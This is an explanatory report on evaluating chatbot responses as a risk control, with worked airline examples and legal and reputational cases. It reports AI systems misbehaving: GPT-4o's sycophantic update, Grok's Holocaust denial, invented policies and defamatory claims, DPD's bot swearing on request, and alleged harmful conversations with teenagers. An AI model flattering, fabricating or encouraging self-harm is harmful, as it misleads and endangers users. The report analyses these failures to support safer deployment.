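# Checking the correctness and toxicity of language-model responses to prevent legal and reputational harm

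## What it means to use evaluation as a control

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and a response is the text it returns to one user message. Companies use these models to answer customers' questions about orders, bookings and bills. Most responses are useful, some are false, and a few are abusive. A false response can lose customers money and lead them to claim it back from the company, and an abusive one can be reported in the newspapers. Evaluation means judging responses against a stated standard, and whether it protects the company depends largely on what happens after the judgment.

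### How a response comes about

Older customer chatbots matched a customer's question to predetermined responses, as Stanley and Lettie (2024) describe in *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a report for the American research organisation MITRE. People had written every response, and a lawyer could read them all before launch.

A language model has no such stock. It builds a response one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the lengthened text, until the draw produces a marker that ends the response. Suppose a customer asks an airline how long they have to cancel a ticket for a full refund, and the right answer is 24 hours. After the words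 "You can cancel within", the model might give "24" a probability of 0.93 and "48" a probability of 0.05, with the remainder spread over other tokens. About one customer in twenty then reads "48 hours", in a sentence just as confident as the correct one. (The random draw is only one of several reasons why the same question can get different answers.)

No step in this loop compares the finished sentence with the airline's fare rules. Developers often use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches the company's documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. This makes a correct answer more likely but does not guarantee one. As Stanley and Lettie point out, the search becomes less likely to find all the relevant documents as the collection grows, and the model may still misstate the ones it receives.

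A language model writes its response just before the customer reads it, so nobody at the company has approved the text. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026), guidance from COSO, an American private-sector body that publishes a framework for internal control, advises managers to treat a model's outputs as "claims requiring validation".

A hypothetical airline's assistant gives 1,000,000 responses a month. Although 99% are correct, the other 1% still amounts to 10,000 incorrect responses a month, or more than 300 a day. One response in 100,000 is toxic, meaning abusive, hateful, threatening or demeaning as the airline's policy defines those words. That makes ten a month, or about one every three days. The 1% and the one in 100,000 are failure rates, meaning the share of responses that are incorrect or toxic before anything stops them.

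### What risk managers call a control

In its 2018 risk management guidelines, the International Organization for Standardization defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk". ERA's *Control*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces the definition with notes that almost any process, policy, device or practice can qualify and that a control may not always have its intended effect.

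For customer-facing models, it is more useful to define a control somewhat more narrowly, as a fixed procedure that makes a harmful event less likely, detects it, or limits its damage. A rota under which someone reads 500 responses every day is a control, but an engineer noticing an odd response by chance is not.

A preventive control acts before the harm. The airline might check every refund period in a response against its fare rules, and withhold the response if any of them is wrong. A detective control, such as the daily reading of 500 sent responses, finds the harm afterwards. At the airline's failure rates, the readers would find about five incorrect responses a day, but a toxic one only about every 200 days. A corrective control limits or repairs the damage. For example, the airline replaces the faulty version with the previous one and writes to the customers who got the wrong refund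 period.

*Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, recognises only preventive and detective controls as separate types and treats correction as the second half of detection. ISO27001security, a website on information-security standards, lists all three as types in the standard ISO/IEC 27002. GAO joins detection and correction because the effectiveness of a detective control depends on how promptly someone corrects what it finds, which matters even if one counts them separately. If the airline's readers discover a wrong refund period on Monday and nobody changes anything until Thursday, customers keep receiving it for three days. GAO also tells managers to consider preventive controls first, because they are generally the most cost-efficient.

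### When an evaluation becomes a control

An evaluation is a control only if a score below a fixed limit triggers an action. Suppose the airline puts 1,000 questions to its assistant every quarter and reports the share of correct responses to management. The score is 99% in spring and 96% in summer. If the airline would have carried on in the same way at 99%, 96% or 90%, the exercise is only a measurement and has not changed anyone's risk, however careful the questions and the marking. The airline could turn it into a control by deciding, before anyone sees the score, that no version goes live under 98.5%. The quarterly exercise would then be a release test, which is a set of questions put to the system before a version goes live, with a pass mark.

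Some recent release systems build this distinction into their settings. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes one that an Italian consulting firm uses for assistants that answer from a client's documents. Each measure has one of three modes. A failed measure in "block" mode stops the release, and one in "review" mode sends the case to a person. Measures in "observe" mode appear in the report but do not affect the decision. The exceptions are a short list of critical failures, such as leaked personal data, which block a release even if somebody has set them to "observe" by mistake. Moving a measure from "observe" to "block" makes it a control without changing the measurement. A case with no results at all is treated as "not evaluable" rather than as a pass, and it prevents automatic promotion of the whole version.

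Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a similar arrangement used during four weeks of work on a marketing assistant. Each new build had to reach a pass mark on five measures. For example, at least 95% of the safety tests had to succeed, and at least 80% of the responses that relied on looked-up information had to show their evidence. A build that met all five could go ahead. The system rejected a build if any measure fell below 70% of its pass mark (below 56% for evidence), and engineers reviewed the builds in between. The procedure rejected two builds over 38 test runs. Both would have gone through without the evidence measure, which shows that a single measure can decide a release. The study covers one internal product before public release, so it doesn't estimate how many customer complaints such a test prevents.

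An assistant that handles refunds badly can still have a respectable average score if it does well on baggage and seat selection. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for high-stakes uses, therefore makes release conditional on meeting a threshold for every dimension of quality, and accepts stopping without a release as a legitimate outcome. This second provision is harder to follow than to agree to, but a failed test will not prevent a release if the launch date is fixed.

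OpenAI ran into a version of this problem on April 25, 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog, quotes the company's account that evaluations before the release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the remark of some expert testers that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", and OpenAI's explanation that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. None of the company's release evaluations tracked this kind of flattery.

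Nobody had measured the update's sycophancy directly, and the testers who sensed it had no rule that let them stop the launch. Withdrawing the update was a fairly quick corrective control, but it came only after the update had reached users. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI later promised to treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, which would let testers' concerns stop one.

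A test can still be unreliable when its result has a fixed consequence. Zeloni and colleagues simulated releases in which the new version was worse than the old one. Their system promoted the worse version in 22.2% to 35.1% of cases, depending on the conditions, compared with 29.3% to 41.8% for a simpler rule.

### Checking a single response

A release test covers a whole version, while a run-time check covers a single response before the user sees it. Like a release test, a run-time check must lead to an action when a response fails. The system can block the response, replace it with a fixed text, or send it to a member of staff. COSO gives an example from accounting, where a system posts a matched transaction automatically only if its confidence exceeds a validated level and no policy exception arises, and queues everything else for a person. The airline could treat refund answers in the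 same way.

Whether a check is a preventive or a detective control depends on when it runs. The Amazon Web Services documentation page *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two settings for the same filter. In the first, the software holds back each portion of a response until the filter has scanned it, which delays the text slightly. This is a preventive control, because the user never sees an insult that the filter catches. In the second, the software sends each portion as soon as it is ready and scans it in the meantime. This is at least partly a detective control, because the user may have read an insult, and perhaps taken a screenshot, before the filter catches it.

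### Training and warnings are different measures

Developers also train models to behave better, for example by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. Training changes the probabilities from which the software draws all later responses, while evaluation judges the responses without changing those probabilities. If better training halved the airline's share of incorrect responses to 0.5%, there would still be 5,000 a month, and the training would not identify them. The airline would also need an evaluation to find out that the share had halved. Maiorano likewise writes that training can align a model with its developer's intentions, but a system in production still needs safety evaluation while it runs. A bad test result is a common reason to train a model again.

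A warning such as "This assistant can make mistakes" involves no judgment of the response either. The customer still receives the wrong refund period, and the company hopes they will check it. Stanley and Lettie doubt that this works well. Users may ignore the notice, avoid the chatbot, or double-check everything it tells them, which defeats its purpose. They add that controlled studies do not support the claim that website disclaimers encourage responsible use, and they recommend such notices only alongside other measures. Whether a warning helps in court is a separate question. Training and warnings can both count as controls under the broad ISO definition, but neither is a form of evaluation.

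### Misses and false alarms

A checker is anything or anyone that judges a response, such as a written rule, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), another language model or a person. All checkers make two kinds of mistakes, which harm different people. Suppose experts have marked 10 of 100 responses as bad and 90 as good, and a checker then judges the same 100. Bad responses are far more common in this example than at the airline, to keep the counting easy.

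| | Checker flags it | Checker lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good responses | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of bad responses that the checker lets through, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of good responses that it wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Dividing both counts by all 100 responses would wrongly give 2% and 9%, and make the checker appear to miss almost no bad responses.

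Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. This checker judged 89 responses correctly, flagging 8 bad ones and letting through 81 good ones. A checker that never flagged anything would judge 90 correctly but catch none of the bad ones.

At the airline, a 20% miss rate means 2,000 of the 10,000 incorrect responses still reach customers each month. If the same rate held for toxic responses, two of the ten would also get through. False alarms are less visible, but they leave customers who asked a reasonable question with a refusal or a wait. When bad responses are rare, false alarms can far outnumber the bad responses caught.

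### Several imperfect layers

If no single checker is good enough, the obvious step is to use several measures in a row. Stanley and Lettie worked out how to do this for public chatbots in September 2024, when many organisations were first offering language models to the public. They selected 52 incidents from a public database of AI incidents in which a chatbot or similar system had produced text that caused harm or could have. They then collected 30 ways to reduce such harm.

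The report uses the "Swiss cheese model" from safety research, in which each measure is a slice with holes in it and harm occurs when the holes in all the slices line up. It places the slices at six points in a conversation. At the airline, software could first turn away abusive messages or ask the customer to clarify a vague one. It could then answer the most consequential questions, such as those about refunds, with preapproved text. For the rest, developers would test and adjust the model beforehand, an automatic checker would check each response, and staff would review some of them. Finally, the software could show the customer the passage from the fare rules that the response relies on.

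The report catalogues measures without quantifying how much harm each one stops. Stanley and Lettie linked a measure to a risk if they found an example of its use or could explain to each other why it should help. They also warned that automatic filters might block useful responses and fail to block harmful ones, the two errors in the table. MITRE has since turned the catalogue into software. MITRE's *List of Interventions for LLM-Assisted Chatbots* includes 23 tests for problem responses, each using a language model as the judge.

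How much a second checker adds depends on how many of the first one's misses it catches. Suppose the airline's first checker misses 20% of incorrect responses and a second, placed behind it, misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second lets through 30% of the 2,000 incorrect responses that get past the first each month, so 600 reach customers. That number rises to 2,000 if the second checker misses everything the first one missed, and falls to zero if it catches all of it. The two miss rates are the same in all three cases, so the airline cannot work out its protection from them alone. It has to run both checkers on the same responses and count the incorrect ones that get past both. False alarms also add up. If two checkers each wrongly flag 10% of good responses and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will stop 19% of good responses.

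## Legal harm: when a company answers for what its model says

Most incorrect responses never lead to a lawsuit. If the hypothetical airline's checker misses 2,000 of them a month, many of the customers who read them will notice the mistake, never act on it, or lose nothing. A person who wants money or a court order must base the claim on a recognised legal ground, and each ground requires different proof. The main grounds are misrepresentation to a customer, defamation or a violation of personality rights, breach of consumer protection law, and injury from a dangerous or abusive response. The rules differ from country to country, and many of the rulings so far are preliminary.

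### Misrepresentation: Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company misrepresents something to a customer when it gives them false or misleading information. The best-known case about a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the response, a customer who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the response linked to a page on the same website with the airline's actual policy, which did not cover requests made after the journey.

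Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned late applications. Moffatt bought full-price tickets for $794.98 and $845.38 (in Canadian dollars), applied for the reduction on November 17, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed to the link. The employee said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

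Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, for which a claimant must show five things:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. Air Canada did, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The airline's own web page contradicted the chatbot.
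3. It made the statement negligently. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. The customer lost something as a result. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

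Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A third defence relied on the airline's contract terms and failed because Air Canada never produced them.

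Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement fare, including taxes and charges, which was $650.88 less than the $1,630.36 Moffatt reported paying. (The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to an addition error.) Air Canada had to pay the $650.88 plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place in the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the false rule may have come from an older system with prewritten answers. This hardly matters for the reasoning, since Rivers did not distinguish between a chatbot and a static web page. But the finding of negligence rests on very little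 evidence. Rivers heard nothing about what the airline had done to test its chatbot, so he did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough.

The size of such claims depends mostly on whether the same mistake recurs. Suppose 50,000 of the hypothetical airline's customers ask about the refund period each month, and one in twenty, or 2,500, get the answer "48 hours" instead of the correct "24 hours". If 100 of them rely on that answer, cancel on the second day and each lose a $400 ticket, the airline faces $40,000 in possible claims every month from this one error. Scattered mistakes about seat widths and lounge opening times would cost it almost nothing.

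### Personality rights: the Munich judgment

While misrepresentation law protects the person who reads a response, defamation law protects the person it is about, who may never have used the system. If the airline's assistant wrongly tells a customer that a travel agency is a fraud, the agency may have a claim. In Germany, the agency would rely on personality rights, which protect reputation and which companies have in a more limited form than individuals do.

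The most detailed German case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries with links to websites that a language model writes for the search page. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28 (file number 26 O 869/26), the Munich Regional Court considered two overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche*, German for "scam". In January 2026, the overview for the search with that word added began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It connected the publishers with businesses accused of luring people into subscriptions and included advice on how to resist payment demands. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that had nothing to do with the publishers.

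The publishers emailed a complaint to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which their lawyers then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information.

German law lets the victim of such a violation demand that the "interferer" stop. The victim does not have to prove fault for this, although a claim for damages would require it. A direct interferer causes the violation itself, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's. German courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, which have to act only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The case therefore depended on whose statement the overview was.

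The Munich judges gave three grounds for attributing it to Google:

- The system had composed the text in its own words and to its own plan, from the opening "Yes" to the closing advice. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- "Above all", the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the subscription businesses.
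- The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made those claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false claim that takes some investigation to disprove.

Google relied on two earlier decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2013 that court required Google to act on autocomplete suggestions only once it knew of a violation. In 2018 it declined to make search engines check websites in advance, because people could not use the internet without search engines, and because a search engine has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists. The Munich judges did not think either decision covered AI Overviews. They reasoned that an overview is convenient but not essential, since ordinary links already let people find their way around the internet, and that Google can check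 an overview against the pages it was based on without contacting the people who wrote them.

Engineers would call this a groundedness check, which tests whether the documents given to the system support every claim in its response. A working check would have flagged the invented connection. According to LG München I, Google had not compared the texts even after the publishers complained. The judges considered whether the duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but left the question open because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that the duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

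A groundedness check would not have prevented all of Google's difficulties, because a response can agree with its sources and still expose a company to a legal claim. Google cited critical customer reviews from rating sites to support some of the statements, such as the one that nobody answered the publishers' telephone. The judges held that comments from unknown users do not establish that something is true. Because these statements damaged the publishers' reputation, Google had to show that they were accurate, and it could not.

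Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A newspaper is liable for a false headline that readers can understand on its own, even if an article inside corrects it. The judges found that nothing in the overview suggested it might be unreliable, and added that it would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

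The judges considered the accusation of dubious practices an opinion, which German law normally protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. It lost that protection because it rested on the false connection. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because the opinion came from an algorithm rather than a person's conviction.

Two of the publishers' claims failed. One was about the statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency. The judges did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. The other was about the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The judges found this in neither overview, which is slightly puzzling because the first overview, reproduced in the judgment, ends by warning of "a known scheme" that does just those things.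 They held that a court cannot prohibit an opinion that readers form for themselves.

By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and newer ones warned users not to confuse the publishers with a dubious business of a similar kind. Google argued that there was no longer anything to prohibit. The judges disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old statements again. A company whose model writes a new response each time cannot be as sure that a statement is gone as a publisher who deletes it from a web page. Under the Munich injunction, Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each repetition.

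The injunction is provisional. Google said on June 12, 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, Reuters).

### Other German courts

In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court had already accepted that a false AI Overview could in principle break competition law by unlawfully obstructing a business. It dismissed the claim because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land, a news site about digital advertising. The Munich publishers, by contrast, could show that the overview in their case was wrong. A claimant has to establish, among other things, that the response was incorrect, so a company that can show it was correct may not need to argue about who authored it.

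A Berlin court took a different view of AI Overviews four days after the Munich judgment. In LG Berlin II (2026), a company from a perfume and cosmetics group objected under trademark and unfair-competition law to AI-generated content about imitations of its fragrances, and the court rejected its application. As Grünecker explains, the judges thought users understand such texts as summaries of other people's websites, and that the search company only provides the technical framework. They did not regard the summaries as Google's own commercial communication. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* quotes the court calling the overviews a "new search result format".

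The courts disagreed partly because the claims were different. The perfume company objected to how its brands appeared in the summaries, while the publishers objected to a false accusation that no website had made. A court could consistently hold that Google does not advertise imitation perfumes and that it is responsible for accusations its system invents. The courts' descriptions of what a user sees are harder to reconcile, since the Munich judges treated the summary as a finished statement by Google and the Berlin judges treated it as a digest of other people's pages.

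Grünecker finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI-assisted search works, and warns that companies might filter too much if courts attributed every generated response to them. Excessive filtering produces false alarms. For example, a search company that fears a fine for each false accusation may also suppress accurate warnings about real scams.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Vetrugno compares the Munich judgment with the Frankfurt decision and two others. The Hamburg Regional Court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and the Higher Regional Court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law in May 2026. Vetrugno sees the four as converging on the principle that a company must answer for the output of any generative system it places between itself and the public. The Berlin decision does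 not fit this pattern. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which may give the lower courts some guidance.

### Defamation in American courts

American defamation law depends more heavily on what the speaker knew. The Delaware Superior Court listed the elements in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (July 24, 2026). Under Delaware law, a claimant must show a defamatory statement about them, publication to a third party (one person is enough), a third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite isn't required. The proof must be clear and convincing, and if the defendant is a company, it must concern the state of mind of the people responsible for the publication.

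This last requirement is hard to apply to a language model. A claimant suing a newspaper over a false story can ask what the reporter and editor knew, but when a model writes a false statement, no employee knows at the moment of publication that it exists. Claimants therefore tend to rely on earlier warnings to argue that the company knew its system was producing such statements and let it continue.

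Robert Starbuck, an American filmmaker and activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products made about him between August and October of that year. They include accusations of rape, of having a criminal record and of taking part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck says that all the statements were made up, as were some of the sources cited for them. Google did not contend that the statements were true. Starbuck had complained publicly about an earlier Google chatbot in 2023 and sent Google two letters in the summer of 2025, before the first of the 22 statements.

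Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage, but Judge Adams refused. At this stage, a Delaware judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the claim could succeed, not whether it probably will. Starbuck alleged that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him, a number he had obtained from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on a system he himself accused of habitually producing falsehoods. Applying this standard, Judge Adams replied that the number could be right and that the parties could examine it later.

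The ruling leaves most of the important questions undecided. Google had assumed for its motion that an AI response can be defamatory, and Judge Adams took no position on whether such claims are viable. The parties have yet to establish who apart from Starbuck read the statements, what Google's warnings about accuracy said, whether those readers saw the warnings, and which employees knew what. Google pointed to *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case that OpenAI won partly because of its warnings to users, but Judge Adams noted that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence. Judge Adams may reach a similar conclusion once the parties in the Delaware case have done the same.

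A federal case in Illinois is at a comparable stage. James Keene, an author and television producer who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. In an amended complaint of October 14, Keene alleges that false overviews continued until late September, long after he had told Google about them. If he proves this, it will help him argue that Google knew the overviews were false.

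Unlike Starbuck, an ordinary company or private person usually does not have to prove actual malice, and in many American states negligence is enough. Under Tennessee law, for example, which Google wanted the court to apply to Starbuck, a claimant who is not a public figure can succeed by showing that the defendant negligently failed to find out the truth.

Wolf River Electric, a solar energy company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after an AI Overview wrongly listed it among companies that the state's attorney general was suing for deceptive sales practices. Wolf River alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the overview, and it seeks more than $100 million. A cancelled contract is stronger evidence of damage than the distress that Starbuck describes, because the contract has a dollar value and the customer can testify about why they cancelled. Google could still dispute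 whether the overview caused each cancellation and whether the total is realistic.

### Consumer protection

A company can violate consumer protection law even if no customer lost money. In the European Union, the directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. Similarly, under American federal law, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In both cases, the company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

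Public authorities, as well as individual customers, can bring proceedings, and in Germany consumer associations and competitors can ask a court for an injunction. In the Hamm decision that Vetrugno mentions, German judges applied unfair-competition law to AI output. A consumer association could ask the hypothetical airline's assistant the refund question 200 times, keep the ten or so responses that say "48 hours", and go to court without finding a customer who had missed a deadline.

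This makes an airline's low failure rate less reassuring than it would be under the law of misrepresentation. Most customers would get the right answer, and few of the others would suffer a loss, but an outsider who repeats a question often enough will probably get a wrong answer. It is uncertain whether a court would regard one wrong answer in twenty as a misleading practice. A company that knew of the error and didn't fix it would have a weaker case than one that corrected it promptly.

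### Dangerous and abusive responses

A response can also contribute to a physical injury. Claimants generally rely on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, they have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. For product liability, they have to show that a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, caused the injury. Causation is often the hardest part to prove, because a person's own decisions and circumstances come between the text and the harm.

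Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs a service for chatting with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. She argued that the chatbots had drawn him into an intense and harmful relationship. The company replied that the US Constitution protects the chatbots' output as free speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at that early stage and allowed most of the claims to proceed, including those that treat the app as a product. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so the case produced no verdict on whether the app was defective or caused the death.

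The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in California that August. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had cut short the safety testing of the model he used. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed Adam towards help and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

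Garcia and the Raines complain about conversations that lasted for months, unlike the cases about a false refund rule. A checker that judges each response by itself could pass every message in a conversation that is dangerous as a whole. Customers are unlikely to form such a long relationship with the airline's assistant, but a customer in despair may well write to it, so its release test would need to include such messages.

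Rudeness alone is seldom a legal matter. A customer insulted by an airline's assistant has little basis for a claim in most countries, though the press might report the insult. The law applies when the abuse amounts to something more specific, such as a threat, unlawful discrimination, harassment or incitement to hatred, and the definitions vary considerably between countries.

France, for example, makes it a crime to deny the Holocaust. In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been used to disinfect people against typhus. Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing criminal investigation into X, and in February 2026 investigators searched the company's Paris offices. In a criminal case like this, no claimant has to show a loss, but prosecutors must prove both that the text is illegal and that a person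 or company is criminally responsible for what the model wrote.

In the United States, the same posts would probably not be criminal, because the Constitution protects people's right to deny the Holocaust. A company that offers one assistant in several countries therefore cannot base its toxicity policy only on its home country's law.

### Protections for hosts of other people's content

Social networks and search engines rarely have to pay for their users' false statements, because the law protects companies that carry other people's content. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

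A company whose model composes a new sentence is at least arguably responsible for creating part of it, and if so, the sentence does not come from someone else. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a recorded discussion of the Starbuck case with the law professor Eugene Volokh, explains why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not base its motion in Delaware on Section 230, so Judge Adams had no reason to rule on it. The argument against protection is strongest when the model invents the sentence entirely, and weaker when it repeats a false sentence from a website word for word, since another person wrote that sentence.

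In Europe, Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a company from liability for information it stores at a user's request, as long as the company does not know the information is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. The Munich judges held that Google could not rely on this protection because it had done more than host content. They also pointed out that Article 6 still allows courts to order a company to end a violation. Even a company that qualified for the protection could therefore face an injunction like the one in Munich.

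The Berlin judges placed AI Overviews closer to traditional search. Grünecker argues that the code of practice on AI-generated content, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, supports that view. The code sets out duties of transparency and risk management, and does not treat the provider of a model as the author of every output. But the code is not binding, and the Munich judges found that the AI Act leaves existing claims under national law intact.

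These arguments are of little use to the hypothetical airline, because its assistant answers questions about the airline's tickets from its own fare rules and carries no third-party content. A protection for hosts might become relevant if the assistant displayed hotel reviews by other travellers. If it instead summarised those reviews in its own words, and the summary accused a hotel of something no traveller had written, the airline would be in much the same position as Google in Munich.

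## Reputational harm: how bad responses damage trust

Reputational harm is a loss of trust that changes what customers, investors or business partners do, such as when a customer books with another airline or an investor sells shares. Under this definition, a week of public ridicule is not reputational harm if it doesn't change anyone's behavior. The term here covers harm to the company that offers the model, not to the people and businesses its responses describe, such as Wolf River Electric.

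Legal and reputational harm can occur separately. In February 2023 investors sold shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard giving a doubtful answer about a space telescope, though the answer gave nobody grounds to sue. In May 2026 Google lost the Munich case over AI Overviews, but there is no sign that the injunction, which concerned a publishing house, has led people to use Google less.

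### From one response to a headline

Most bad responses reach only one customer. A response does wider damage only if that customer posts a screenshot or description, other people share it, and, usually, a journalist reports on it. The company may then withdraw the product, and some readers may stop buying from the company.

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths went through most of these steps in February 2026. Its phone assistant, Olive, asked callers for their date of birth and then told some of them that its mother was born in the same year. The AI Incident Database traces the first public reports to Reddit, including one from February 12. On February 24 an X user, who had searched for an explanation and found the same story on Reddit, wrote that Olive had claimed to be a real person and talked about its mother's "angry voice". Screenshots spread and the *Sydney Morning Herald*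 picked up the story, according to Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats*. By February 27 the story had reached the international press through AFP's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026).

The story grew partly because several customers had the same experience and could confirm each other's accounts. Twelve days passed between the Reddit post and the X post, long enough for a company that searches its complaints for recurring oddities to have changed the assistant.

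Woolworths explained that an employee, not the model, had written Olive's remarks several years earlier to make the assistant more personal, and that the company had now removed them. Wilson, an Australian technology journalist, reports that Olive still uses prewritten scripts for some responses. Text that a person has approved can still embarrass a company, and a company that tests only what its model generates will miss lines like these. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that tests of Olive also found pricing errors. Wrong prices are the more serious legal problem, but they are less newsworthy than a supermarket assistant talking about its mother.

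On January 18, 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, posted screenshots of a conversation with the chatbot of the parcel company DPD's British arm. The chatbot had failed to find a missing parcel or put him through to a person. He then asked it for a joke, a poem about how bad DPD was, and some swearing, and it supplied all three. It called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Fortune, 2024). Over a million people saw the post within 24 hours, according to the news site JOE. Fox Business' *DPD AI error causes chatbot to swear* reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

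A million views shows that the incident drew attention, but it is unclear whether DPD lost any business. Shops usually choose the courier, so retailers would have had to move their contracts over a rude poem, which seems unlikely.

### Invented facts: Cursor and Deloitte

In April 2025, a fault in Cursor, a program for writing code made by the American company Anysphere, began logging some users out when they switched between computers. One user asked the support team why and received an email signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device as a security feature. No such policy existed, and a language model had written the email. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers, many of whom work on two or three machines, announced that they were cancelling their subscriptions.

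Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, said that the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI-written support emails. The number of cancellations is not public. In June, Anysphere announced that it had raised $900 million and passed $500 million in annualised revenue, so any loss was small compared with its growth. Some of those who cancelled did so because they believed what the company's support told them, not because they had lost trust in it.

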